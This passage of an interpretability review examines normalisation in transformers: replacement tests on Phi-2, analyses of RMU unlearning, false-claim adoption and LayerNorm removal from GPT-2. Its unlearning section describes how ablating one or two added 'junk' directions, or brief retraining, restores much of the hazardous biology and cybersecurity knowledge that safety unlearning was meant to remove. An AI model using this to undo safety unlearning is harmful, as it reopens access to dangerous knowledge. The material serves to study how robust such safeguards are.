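In one test, Tuomi removed the stream's component along this direction before layer 10, and the share of neuron activations above 0.5 rose from roughly 1% to between 9% and 10%. Doubling the component reduced the share to about 0.2%. At the three layers tested, removal had 23 to 59 times as much effect as subtracting an equally long vector along a random direction. An untrained copy of the model showed almost no response. Similar edits in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also increased or reduced neuron firing, while the random control had almost no effect.

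As in the removals discussed earlier, the random control does not match the effect on the scale. Here, the smaller divisor alone would strengthen other readings by perhaps 6% to 11%. Tuomi therefore ran a second test that keeps the stream's length approximately constant. It takes the component away from the shared direction $m$ and puts the same amount along another direction $v$:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot m)\,m+(x\cdot m)\,v,$$

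where $m$ and $v$ both have length 1. The table gives the results at layer 10. The last column measures how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, with zero meaning no change.

| New direction | Cosine with the old one | Rise in share of activations above 0.5 (percentage points) | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (component removed) | – | 8.45 | 0.516 |
| Old direction with its entries shuffled | −0.003 | 8.40 | 0.950 |
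| Random | 0.011 | 7.78 | 0.484 |
| Sum of the unembedding rows for function words | 0.096 | 7.40 | 0.395 |
| Shared direction from layer 18 | 0.940 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

At this layer of Phi-2, the neurons respond to the shared component because their weights act on it directly, and the change of scale contributes little. If the smaller divisor had activated the neurons, restoring the length should have silenced them again, but it hardly did so unless the new direction was close to the old one.

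This is a much better separation than clipping or tanh allows, but it covers only one layer of one model. The shared direction also differs from the outliers that Qiu and colleagues studied. In the middle layers of Phi-2, its cosine with the residual sink and the massive activations is at most 0.27. The result shows that a large component present at nearly every token can have a strong effect that has little to do with how much it adds to the divisor, but it does not refute outlier-driven rescaling.

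Tuomi recomputed this component's strength at each token with the normalisation divisor held at its average value. The variance rose from 0.62 to 4.25 at layer 8 and from 0.96 to 2.83 at layer 24. So for this component, the usual token-by-token division reduces differences between tokens instead of creating them, which keeps the neurons' thresholds steadier.

The two objects may not be distinct in every model. Tuomi notes that in models with strong massive activations, the average direction concentrates on the same dimensions. Removing an outlier in such a model could both change the normalisation scale and take away the offset that keeps MLP neurons inactive. This is unlikely for the residual sink at dimension 304, because the tiny gains there pass so little of it to the next layer, but it could happen in a model with larger gains at its outlier dimensions.

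A researcher could use the replacement test to answer this question for such models by moving a residual sink's value into a direction that the next layer barely reads. If the layer's output stayed the same, the sink would be acting only through its size. If the output changed as much as it does when the sink is removed, the layer would be reading the sink itself.

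## Can a model's knowledge be suppressed by adding a large unrelated vector?

The gain formula implies that adding a long enough vector to the residual stream could stop a model from using knowledge without erasing it. Researchers have described two situations that look like this. In the first, a training method called RMU makes models forget hazardous material by pushing their activations towards a large random vector. A larger normalisation scale could explain this effect, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the second, models repeat a false claim from the prompt although they give the right answer without it. Here, measurements of the stream's length are evidence against the same explanation.

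### How RMU works

Unlearning means training a model to lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts on the residual stream at one intermediate layer. The training data consist of hazardous texts to forget and ordinary texts to retain, and fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

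Here $h(x)$ is the stream at that layer in the model under training, $h_0(x)$ is the stream in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random vector of length 1. $c$ sets the target length, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. Training pushes the stream towards the same vector at every token of hazardous texts, while keeping it close to $h_0(x)$ on ordinary texts.

The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Random guessing would score 25%. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut the score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 63.7% to 28.8% on biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

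The random vector in RMU points mostly along the all-ones direction, with a cosine of about 0.87, because the method draws each entry from between 0 and 1 before setting the length. Centring in LayerNorm would remove this component, which accounts for three quarters of the vector's squared length. Zephyr-7B uses RMSNorm, which does not centre, so the whole vector counts towards the normalisation scale.

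### Removing the added vector

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal note based on a few days' work, compared the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original on hazardous prompts. The two models' residual streams differed sharply from the start of layer 8, the point targeted in RMU training, and the norm of the RMU model's stream jumped there. The RMU model's answers were gibberish. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU mostly works by flooding the stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts.

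They then used directional ablation to remove two junk directions, one for each topic. The answers became coherent again, and the model regained about 71% of its lost score on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model.

The rest may have a different cause. RMU's fine-tuning changed only the output weights of MLP neurons. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that the neurons that now write junk used to contribute useful information on the same topics, which removing the junk would not restore. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

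*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a later analysis of Gemma-2-2B based on an undergraduate thesis, gave similar results. Removing one direction shared by both topics recovered about three quarters of the lost biology score and two thirds of the lost cybersecurity score. The cybersecurity figure is less certain because that score had fallen only from 34.9% to 26.8%.

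In that model, the separate biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh takes as a sign of a shared mechanism. But two independent random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so the similarity may come mostly from how RMU samples its target vectors.

Removing random directions recovered nothing, and duahaulaplanh concludes that the recovery is not a side effect of changing the stream's norm. The control cannot support this conclusion because removing a random direction hardly changes the norm, as explained earlier. Removing the junk reduces the norm but also deletes a signal that later layers may read. Neither study held the normalisation scale fixed, so either effect could explain the recovery.

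The recovery also does not show how much of the original content was left at layer 8, because the next normalisation would scale even a small remnant back to normal length once the unrelated vector was gone.

### Does the vector's length matter, or its direction?

RMU's effectiveness depends on the target's length. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not later ones, where the stream on hazardous text was already longer than the target. Setting the target to five times the stream's original length made unlearning effective at most layers. If the original content survived at right angles to a vector five times as long, it would reach the next layer at 20% of its normal strength.

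This fits the gating account but does not rule out other explanations. Where RMU failed, training had not changed the residual stream's length or brought the stream to the target vector. The stream had therefore not turned towards the target either, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of direction.

The same paper explains RMU's effect in terms of confidence. Suppose training succeeds, so that the stream on hazardous text is $cu+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. To first order, the logits are then

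$$W_U\,g(cu)+W_U\,J_g(cu)\,\epsilon,$$

where $g$ stands for all the later layers and $J_g$ for their Jacobian. The first term is the same for every hazardous text, and the second is noise. Dang and colleagues expected such logits to show low confidence. On 3,260 questions, the highest logit for each generated token did tend to be lower than in the original model, and it varied less. (The highest logit is an imperfect measure, because it also changes when all the logits shift together.)

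A larger final divisor would also lower the highest logit, but this theory does not depend on one. Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, but in one respect normalisation works against this. The Jacobian of the next normalisation shrinks in proportion to $1/c$, so the same error should disturb the next layer less.

Li and colleagues suggested that RMU works by increasing the norm of the residual stream rather than through any specific direction. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of direction by training models to add a chosen vector to the stream on hazardous text while keeping the stream's original content. A random vector cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a vector along a direction associated with truthful answers cut it to 28.2%, so the choice of direction made little difference to the unlearning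 itself.

The vector's direction made a large difference to other behaviour. The truth vector raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random vector left it at 38.4%. A vector for positive sentiment reduced the model's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.5% to 43.9%, while a random vector reduced it to 77.1%. A change of scale alone would not favour truth or positive sentiment, so later layers presumably read the added vector directly.

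Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B to remove the truth component on hazardous text instead of adding to it. The WMDP score fell to 32.9%, compared with 50.2% when they removed a random component. Removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, so a larger scale cannot explain this result. But the general-knowledge score also fell by about six points, so the removal may have done broader damage.

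Another experiment had different results in two models. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used features of a sparse autoencoder to detect biology-related text. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they set it to a large negative value, which adds a long vector opposite to the feature's direction. Setting the feature to zero instead had no noticeable effect. As a control, they added the vectors of randomly chosen features whenever the original features were active.

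In gemma-2-2b-it, adding random vectors caused much less unlearning than adding the chosen feature, and did more damage to predictions on ordinary text. In gemma-2b-it, random vectors worked just as well, as we would expect if only length mattered. But in one example from gemma-2b-it, adding a large enough multiple of the chosen feature moved more than 99% of the probability from the correct answer to a wrong one. A larger divisor in the final normalisation layer could not have changed the top answer, although a change of scale in the middle of the network might have.

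*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains RMU without a change of scale. If the stream reaches the same vector on every hazardous text, later layers receive nothing that distinguishes the texts and must process them all in the same way. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. This is compatible with that explanation, but also with the model giving a default answer because the question reaches its later layers too weakly. Complete collapse to a single vector is unlikely in the models where ablation recovered most of the biology score, since some information about the questions must have remained in the stream.

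### What a frozen-scale test would show

To separate these explanations in Zephyr-7B, a researcher could record the RMU model's divisors at every normalisation from layer 8 onwards, with and without the junk. The frozen-scale test would then combine one run's divisors with the other run's content. The table gives the expected effect on the WMDP score.

| Main cause of the unlearning | Junk removed, scale free to fall | Junk removed, scale kept large | Junk kept, scale made small |
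|---|---|---|---|
| Larger normalisation scale | Recovers | Stays low | Recovers |
| Later layers read the junk | Recovers | Recovers | Stays low |
| Neurons lost their old function, or the content is gone | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |

Existing studies cover only the first of the three interventions. The second is the most informative because layer 8 would receive every signal orthogonal to the junk exactly as weakly as before, but without the junk. The third is harder to interpret because the junk would reach later layers at an unusually large size and could itself disrupt them.

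Disturbed attention could belong to either of the first two rows, because the added vector could enter a head's queries and keys and change the attention scores directly, or the larger divisor could shrink the scores and spread attention more evenly. Freezing the divisors only at the inputs to attention would show how much the second effect matters. Several causes could also operate together, in which case the model's score would recover only partly.

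### When a model follows a false claim

In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) asked whether dilution explains why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contradicts it. They combined 300 multiple-choice questions with false claims, presented in the prompt as fact or as the preferred answer. They kept the cases where a model answered correctly without the claim but adopted the false answer with it.

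Let $x$ be the stream at the last token without the claim and $x+\Delta$ the stream with it. Zhang and Lin also derived the formula given earlier for a write at right angles, and tested it with two measurements. The first was the length ratio $\gamma=\lVert x\rVert/\lVert x+\Delta\rVert$, which should be well below 1 if dilution is responsible. The second was the cosine between $\Delta$ and the correct answer's unembedding row $w$. A value near −1 would mean direct suppression, while they took a value near 0 as a sign that an unrelated vector had rotated the stream.

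| Model | Length ratio | Cosine with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

The correct answer's logit often fell from strongly positive to near zero or below. A ratio of 0.978 would lower it by only 2.2%, and the ratios in the other two models would raise it slightly. A change in RMSNorm's divisor also cannot turn a positive logit negative. Zhang and Lin therefore reject dilution as a general explanation, though they count Llama as a case of it. They conclude that the false claim adds a nearly orthogonal vector, which rotates the stream away from the correct answer.

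The measurements support the first conclusion but not the second. With $w$ as the folded readout, and leaving out a constant factor, the new logit is

$$L_{\text{new}}=\gamma\left(L_{\text{old}}+\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

If $\Delta$ were exactly orthogonal to $w$, the second term would be zero and the logit could change only through the length ratio. Rotation by an orthogonal vector is therefore the same effect as dilution. Since the length hardly changed, most of the drop must come from the part of $\Delta$ that points against the correct answer.

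Even a small cosine between $\Delta$ and the correct answer can have a large effect on the logit, because the original stream's cosine with the answer may also be small. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 or less in magnitude. If the original stream has a cosine of 0.15 with the answer, and $\Delta$ is as long as the stream and has a cosine of −0.146 with the answer, almost the whole logit disappears.

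Zhang and Lin's own regressions also suggest this. The cosine accounted for 90% of the variation in the logit's fall in Qwen and 87% in GLM, though some correlation is inevitable because the fall depends on $w\cdot\Delta$ in the formula.

It is also unclear whether the correct answer was ever present to be suppressed. $\Delta$ is the difference between two runs with different prompts, not a vector that the model added to a finished answer. With the false claim in the prompt, the model may have written less of the correct answer into the residual stream in the first place. The results therefore do not establish Zhang and Lin's conclusion that the model keeps the correct answer intact and merely bypasses it.

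### Suppression by direct opposition

Unlearning can also strengthen the activity of neurons that lower the correct answer's probability. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used several methods, including RMU, to make small Llama and Qwen models forget facts about celebrities. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. Erasing knowledge should weaken the positive scores, but negative scores mostly grew by more than positive scores fell. Yang and colleagues concluded that these methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

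Further training restored some of the suppressed knowledge. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the RMU version of Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 52.6% of the other questions that it had got wrong after unlearning. After retraining on unrelated instructions instead, it correctly answered only 14.3%, which is weak evidence of recovery because guessing among the three options would give 33%.

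A negative score alone does not show that a write opposes a readout. Because the gradient passes through the normalisation layers, a long write orthogonal to the readout can also get a negative score. If the write is also orthogonal to the rest of the stream and accounts for half of the stream's squared length, its score for that readout is minus half the current reading. Yang and colleagues also count entries of attention queries and keys as neurons, although these do not write to the stream, and many of the new negative scores belong to these entries.

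The same study has clearer evidence of opposition for gradient difference, a method that trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely while preserving other answers. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. In layers 18 to 27 of the unlearned Llama model, the correct answer scored higher about 20% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A larger divisor could not have reversed the order of the two scores, so the reversal must have come from the stream itself.

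## How can the gating be removed, and what is lost?

Normalisation can gate signals only because its divisor depends on what components write. To remove the gating, a researcher can fix the divisor during one analysis, delete a write that changes it, or retrain the model to work with a constant divisor. Designers can also add another way to control signal strength, but this does not remove the gate.

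### Fixing the scale or removing one write

Freezing the divisor at its recorded value takes almost no work, but it changes only the researcher's calculation. The running model still rescales its signals, so Baroni and colleagues call freezing an imperfect approximation, and it led to the attribution errors described earlier.

Ablating a component changes the running model. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together, entropy fell by more than 3% and the loss changed by only 0.1%. Removing a known gate can therefore have little effect on the loss, but every other component can still change the scale, and the method works only for components that somebody has already identified. It is also unclear how the neurons in GPT-2 XL differ. Baroni and colleagues describe that model as an exception because the same ablation made it more confident,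 but the fall in entropy means that GPT-2 Medium became more confident too.

### Replacing the divisor with a constant

To remove the gating everywhere, one has to get rid of the division by a token's own scale. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2’s LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, did this for GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues extended the approach to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

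$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\bar\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over many tokens, frozen at the moment of replacement. Since $\bar\sigma$ is the same for every token, the whole operation folds into the next layer's weights. An orthogonal write then has no effect on the readout.

A constant divisor suits only tokens whose stream has about the average length. If the standard deviation at a token is ten times the average, the next layer receives an input ten times as long as usual. Replacing every LayerNorm at once damages the model beyond repair, so the procedure goes in stages:

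1. Fine-tune the model normally for 20 to 50 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each step uses about half a million tokens.
2. Replace the normalisation before the first layer's MLP, fine-tune for two to four steps, and continue layer by layer.
3. Do the same for the normalisation that feeds the attention queries and keys, and then for the values. GPT-2 uses one normalisation for all three, but splitting it made fine-tuning more stable.
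4. Replace the final normalisation and continue fine-tuning.

In GPT-2 XL, this amounts to 145 replacements. An extra loss encourages the model to keep the stream's scale similar at all tokens:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the residual stream at token $t$, just before the final normalisation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over all tokens except the first token and end-of-text markers, whose residual vectors are unusually long. The penalty still applies to these excluded tokens, so it pushes their vectors towards the ordinary length. An early version without this loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

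Gradients exploded most often while the normalisation for the values was being removed. In some runs, the MLP normalisation or the query and key normalisation could be removed from all layers at once, but removing the value normalisation always required gaps between replacements.

GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as many fine-tuning tokens (about 413 million against 157 million). Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that removal could scale further. But the extrapolation is based on four schedules, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning.

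### The cost in loss

The table gives the loss on held-out OpenWebText. The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The last column gives the gap on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection of text.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control | Gap on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
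| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

All four models without LayerNorm had a lower loss than the original GPT-2, but only because they had been fine-tuned on this kind of text, so the fair comparison is with the control. A loss gap of 0.067 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token is about 6% lower, and a gap of 0.014 means that it is about 1% lower.

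Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm gives a small, persistent benefit. But the size of that benefit must depend partly on the removal procedure, because Heimersheim's version of GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.014, only 0.025 above its own control. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of plausible sentence endings, it scored 29.5% against the control's 29.8%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

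On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The three sequences contained characters or combinations of characters that do not occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab after a line break. In two of them, the loss was just over 50 at the first such character and then returned to normal. Later in those two sequences, almost every token had a loss in the thousands or hundreds of thousands.

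A final normalisation prevents errors of this size. The normalised vector has a limited length, so the model's weights set an upper limit on every logit. With a constant divisor, the logits grow in proportion to the length of the stream vector, without limit. The filtered test set leaves out sequences with these unfamiliar tokens, so its small gaps don't measure this risk.

### Confidence and the first token

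Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. This confirms that these neurons have no sizeable direct effect. Fine-tuning had changed their weights little. Their output weights still had large norms, and they still wrote mostly into the effective null space.

The model also became more confident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. (The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019 with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is evidently 0.019.)

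Losing the entropy neurons can explain only part of this. Removing LayerNorm lowered the entropy by about 12%, roughly four times as much as ablating the three neurons in the original model. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Losing the entropy neurons could therefore explain why GPT-2 Small is more confident without LayerNorm, but hardly why its loss is higher.

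Baroni and colleagues write that all their models without LayerNorm are significantly overconfident. This description fits GPT-2 Medium much better than GPT-2 XL. The XL model's entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm, so ordinary fine-tuning affected confidence more than removing LayerNorm did. Its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Removing LayerNorm also gave the first token's residual stream an ordinary length. In GPT-2 Medium, this length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 with LayerNorm, but stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the model without it. The extra loss encourages this change, but it also appeared in runs without that loss. The change makes sense as an adaptation, because a constant divisor would pass a stream of length 3,600 to the next layer at several times the usual strength.

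Attention sinks mostly remained. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. A long stream is evidently not necessary for most of these sinks. The first token can still supply a distinctive key if its stream points in an unusual direction, whatever its length. Some of the remaining sinks may be left over from the original training, since the model was fine-tuned for only 500 steps.

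### Fading normalisation out

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove normalisation gradually in all the chosen layers at once. Their TaperNorm mixes RMSNorm with a fixed linear map:

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(x;g)=g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x.$$

The number $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, which leaves only the linear map. The gain $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$ and continues to learn. Just before the fading begins, the method sets the constant $c$ so that the two parts agree as closely as possible:

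$$c=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\lVert\gamma\odot x\rVert^2/\mathrm{RMS}(x)\bigr]}{\mathbb E\bigl[\lVert\gamma\odot x\rVert^2\bigr]}.$$

This is an average of $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ in which longer vectors count more. Suppose one token has an RMS of 1, another has an RMS of 10, and all the gains are 1. Then $c$ is 0.109, which gives the longer vector an RMS of 1.09, close to the correct value of 1, but gives the shorter one an RMS of only 0.11. Dividing by the average RMS of 5.5 instead would give 1.8 and 0.18. Neither constant suits both tokens, so the model has to adapt as $g$ falls.

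The final normalisation turned out to be different from the others. While it is in place, making the last stream vector longer does not change the loss. Without it, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards longer vectors whenever the correct token already ranks first. If its logit leads the next one by $m$ and its probability is $p$, then

$$x\cdot\nabla_x L\le-(1-p)\,m<0,$$

which means that the loss falls as $x$ gets longer. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, for example, doubling the stream lowers the loss from 0.14 to 0.02. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing". Their proof covers only correct predictions. Confident mistakes push the other way, so the growth should eventually stop on text that is hard to predict. In their experiments, however, the logits did grow rapidly when nothing held them back.

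To prevent this, they add a penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb E[(\mathrm{RMS}(x)-s)^2]$, with the target $s$ fixed when the fading starts. The target in Baroni and colleagues' extra loss changes with each batch, so their loss evens out scale across tokens but allows the scale of all tokens to grow together.

Kanavalau and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The models had eight layers and between 1 and 30 million parameters. Normalisation worked at full strength only for the first 5% of training and then faded. Removing every normalisation layer except the final one raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final one too raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one run with an unusually high loss.

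They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with the LayerNorm form of the method. The table shows the increase in OpenWebText loss over the same control models as before.

| GPT-2 size | Baroni and colleagues | TaperNorm, final LayerNorm kept | TaperNorm, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

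The difference between the last two columns is the increase in loss from removing the final normalisation, and with it the gate that entropy neurons use. The increase is at most 0.017, and in GPT-2 Large the loss was slightly lower without the final normalisation. Differences this small could partly reflect chance, since the comparison includes no measure of variation across runs for GPT-2.

GPT-2 XL with all its normalisation gradually removed had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.47 for the control. This is far below 130, so a model without normalisation does not inevitably fail that badly. Removal also made the 30-million-parameter model generate text up to 1.18 times as fast, once the fixed scaling had been folded into the weights.

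### Removal in newer models

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) seems to be the only paper that removes normalisation from a more recent model. It aims for explanations of a model's computation that a computer can check exactly. The model is about the size of GPT-2 Small but uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. The paper replaced all 25 normalisation layers with fixed maps over 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The final loss was 3.2056, only 0.0087 higher than before removal.

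This figure probably understates how much removing LayerNorm worsens performance. The baseline is the model before the extra fine-tuning, which used about 1.3 billion tokens and would probably have lowered the loss if LayerNorm had stayed. Separating the effect of the removal from that of the fine-tuning would require a control like the one in the GPT-2 experiments.

No one appears to have published a removal of normalisation layers from Llama, Qwen or other current families, or from any model larger than GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues leave newer models to future work. Massive activations could make removal harder, because a constant divisor has to work both for the tokens that have them and for all the others. Kanavalau and colleagues say that their experiments do not test the large outliers found in modern language models.

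A later version of the GPT-2 study reflects this limit in its title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The 2025 version claimed that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later one says that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance at inference, when the finished model is in use. The experiments support this weaker claim much better.

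### Building the rescaling into the architecture

Qiu and colleagues take a different approach. They keep RMSNorm but try to make very large activations unnecessary. Their first design, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension of the stream by a learned number before normalising:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a vector with one entry per dimension. In one model, the entry for dimension 1326 reached 7.19, while RMSNorm's own gain there was 0.06. Compared with a dimension where both numbers are 1, this dimension counts 52 times as much towards the squared length that sets the divisor. Yet the next layer receives it at only 0.43 times the strength, since 7.19 × 0.06 = 0.43. The weights have taken over the job of the outlier, so a much smaller value in the stream can now change the scale just as much. PreAffine therefore makes gating by normalisation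 easier.

Their second design, GatedNorm, adds an explicit gate after RMSNorm. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, it computes

$$y'=y\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\bigr).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to 16 numbers, the smooth swish function makes the step non-linear, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result to one gate value per dimension. The sigmoid keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a gate can weaken a dimension but not amplify it. The extra matrices contain 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of a 2-billion-parameter model (the paper's figure is 2%).

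The table compares models that all use gated attention. The first two result columns are for models with 2 billion parameters, and the last two give average scores on 11 benchmarks for models with 24.6 billion. For the four-bit scores, weights and activations are stored in a four-bit format, which is less accurate when there are outliers.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Final loss | Benchmark score | Four-bit score |
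|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2,800 | 1.957 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The largest activation clearly fell, but the improvements in loss are so small that they could be due to chance. GatedNorm's benchmark gain is more substantial, although more than a third of it comes from one maths test, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. PreAffine lost the most from four-bit storage, probably because large values still appear inside its normalisation step.

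With GatedNorm, the tiny RMSNorm gains described earlier also disappeared. The gain furthest from 1 was 0.73.

Neither design helps a researcher who wants to study components separately. RMSNorm still divides all signals by a shared value, and GatedNorm adds gates that depend on the whole vector. The gate values are explicit, though, so a researcher can record them directly. The slowdown is modest, at about 5% in the 2-billion-parameter model and less than 3% in the larger ones.

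### Not needed at inference, but essential for training?

The GPT-2 results need not contradict the claim by Qiu and colleagues that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for training. Baroni and colleagues started from models already trained with LayerNorm, whereas Qiu and colleagues removed or restricted the rescaling from the start of training, when the weights were still random.

Other results suggest that timing matters. The TinyStories models needed full normalisation only briefly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a model trained from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm ended with a loss 0.11 higher than the model that was trained with LayerNorm and had it removed afterwards. In Qiu and colleagues' 24.6-billion-parameter model, outliers grew rapidly early in training and then gradually shrank. With PreAffine, the surge ended after about the first tenth of training, and with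 GatedNorm it never appeared.

It is still too strong to call normalisation "essential". In the tanh experiments described earlier, adding explicit gates after each tanh, on top of gated attention, lowered the loss to 1.969, only 0.005 above that of an ordinary model with RMSNorm and ungated attention. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that their replacement for normalisation, Derf, which like tanh treats each value separately, outperformed both LayerNorm and RMSNorm outside language modelling, on images, speech and DNA sequences.

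The original GPT-2 depends on its divisors, since it breaks down if they all become constant at once. Fine-tuning produces a different model that predicts text almost as well without them. "Not needed at inference" therefore applies to the fine-tuned model, and the original may still use its divisors as gates.

It is unclear which effects of normalisation are necessary for training. The division keeps each layer's input at a standard size, and it also allows one write to rescale the others. Most experiments that remove normalisation eliminate both effects at once. One could separate them by training a transformer with a divisor that follows the average size of the stream across many tokens. This would keep inputs near a standard size as the weights change, but a write at one token could hardly affect the scale there. If this model trained as well as one with RMSNorm, training would require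 the control of size but not the gate.
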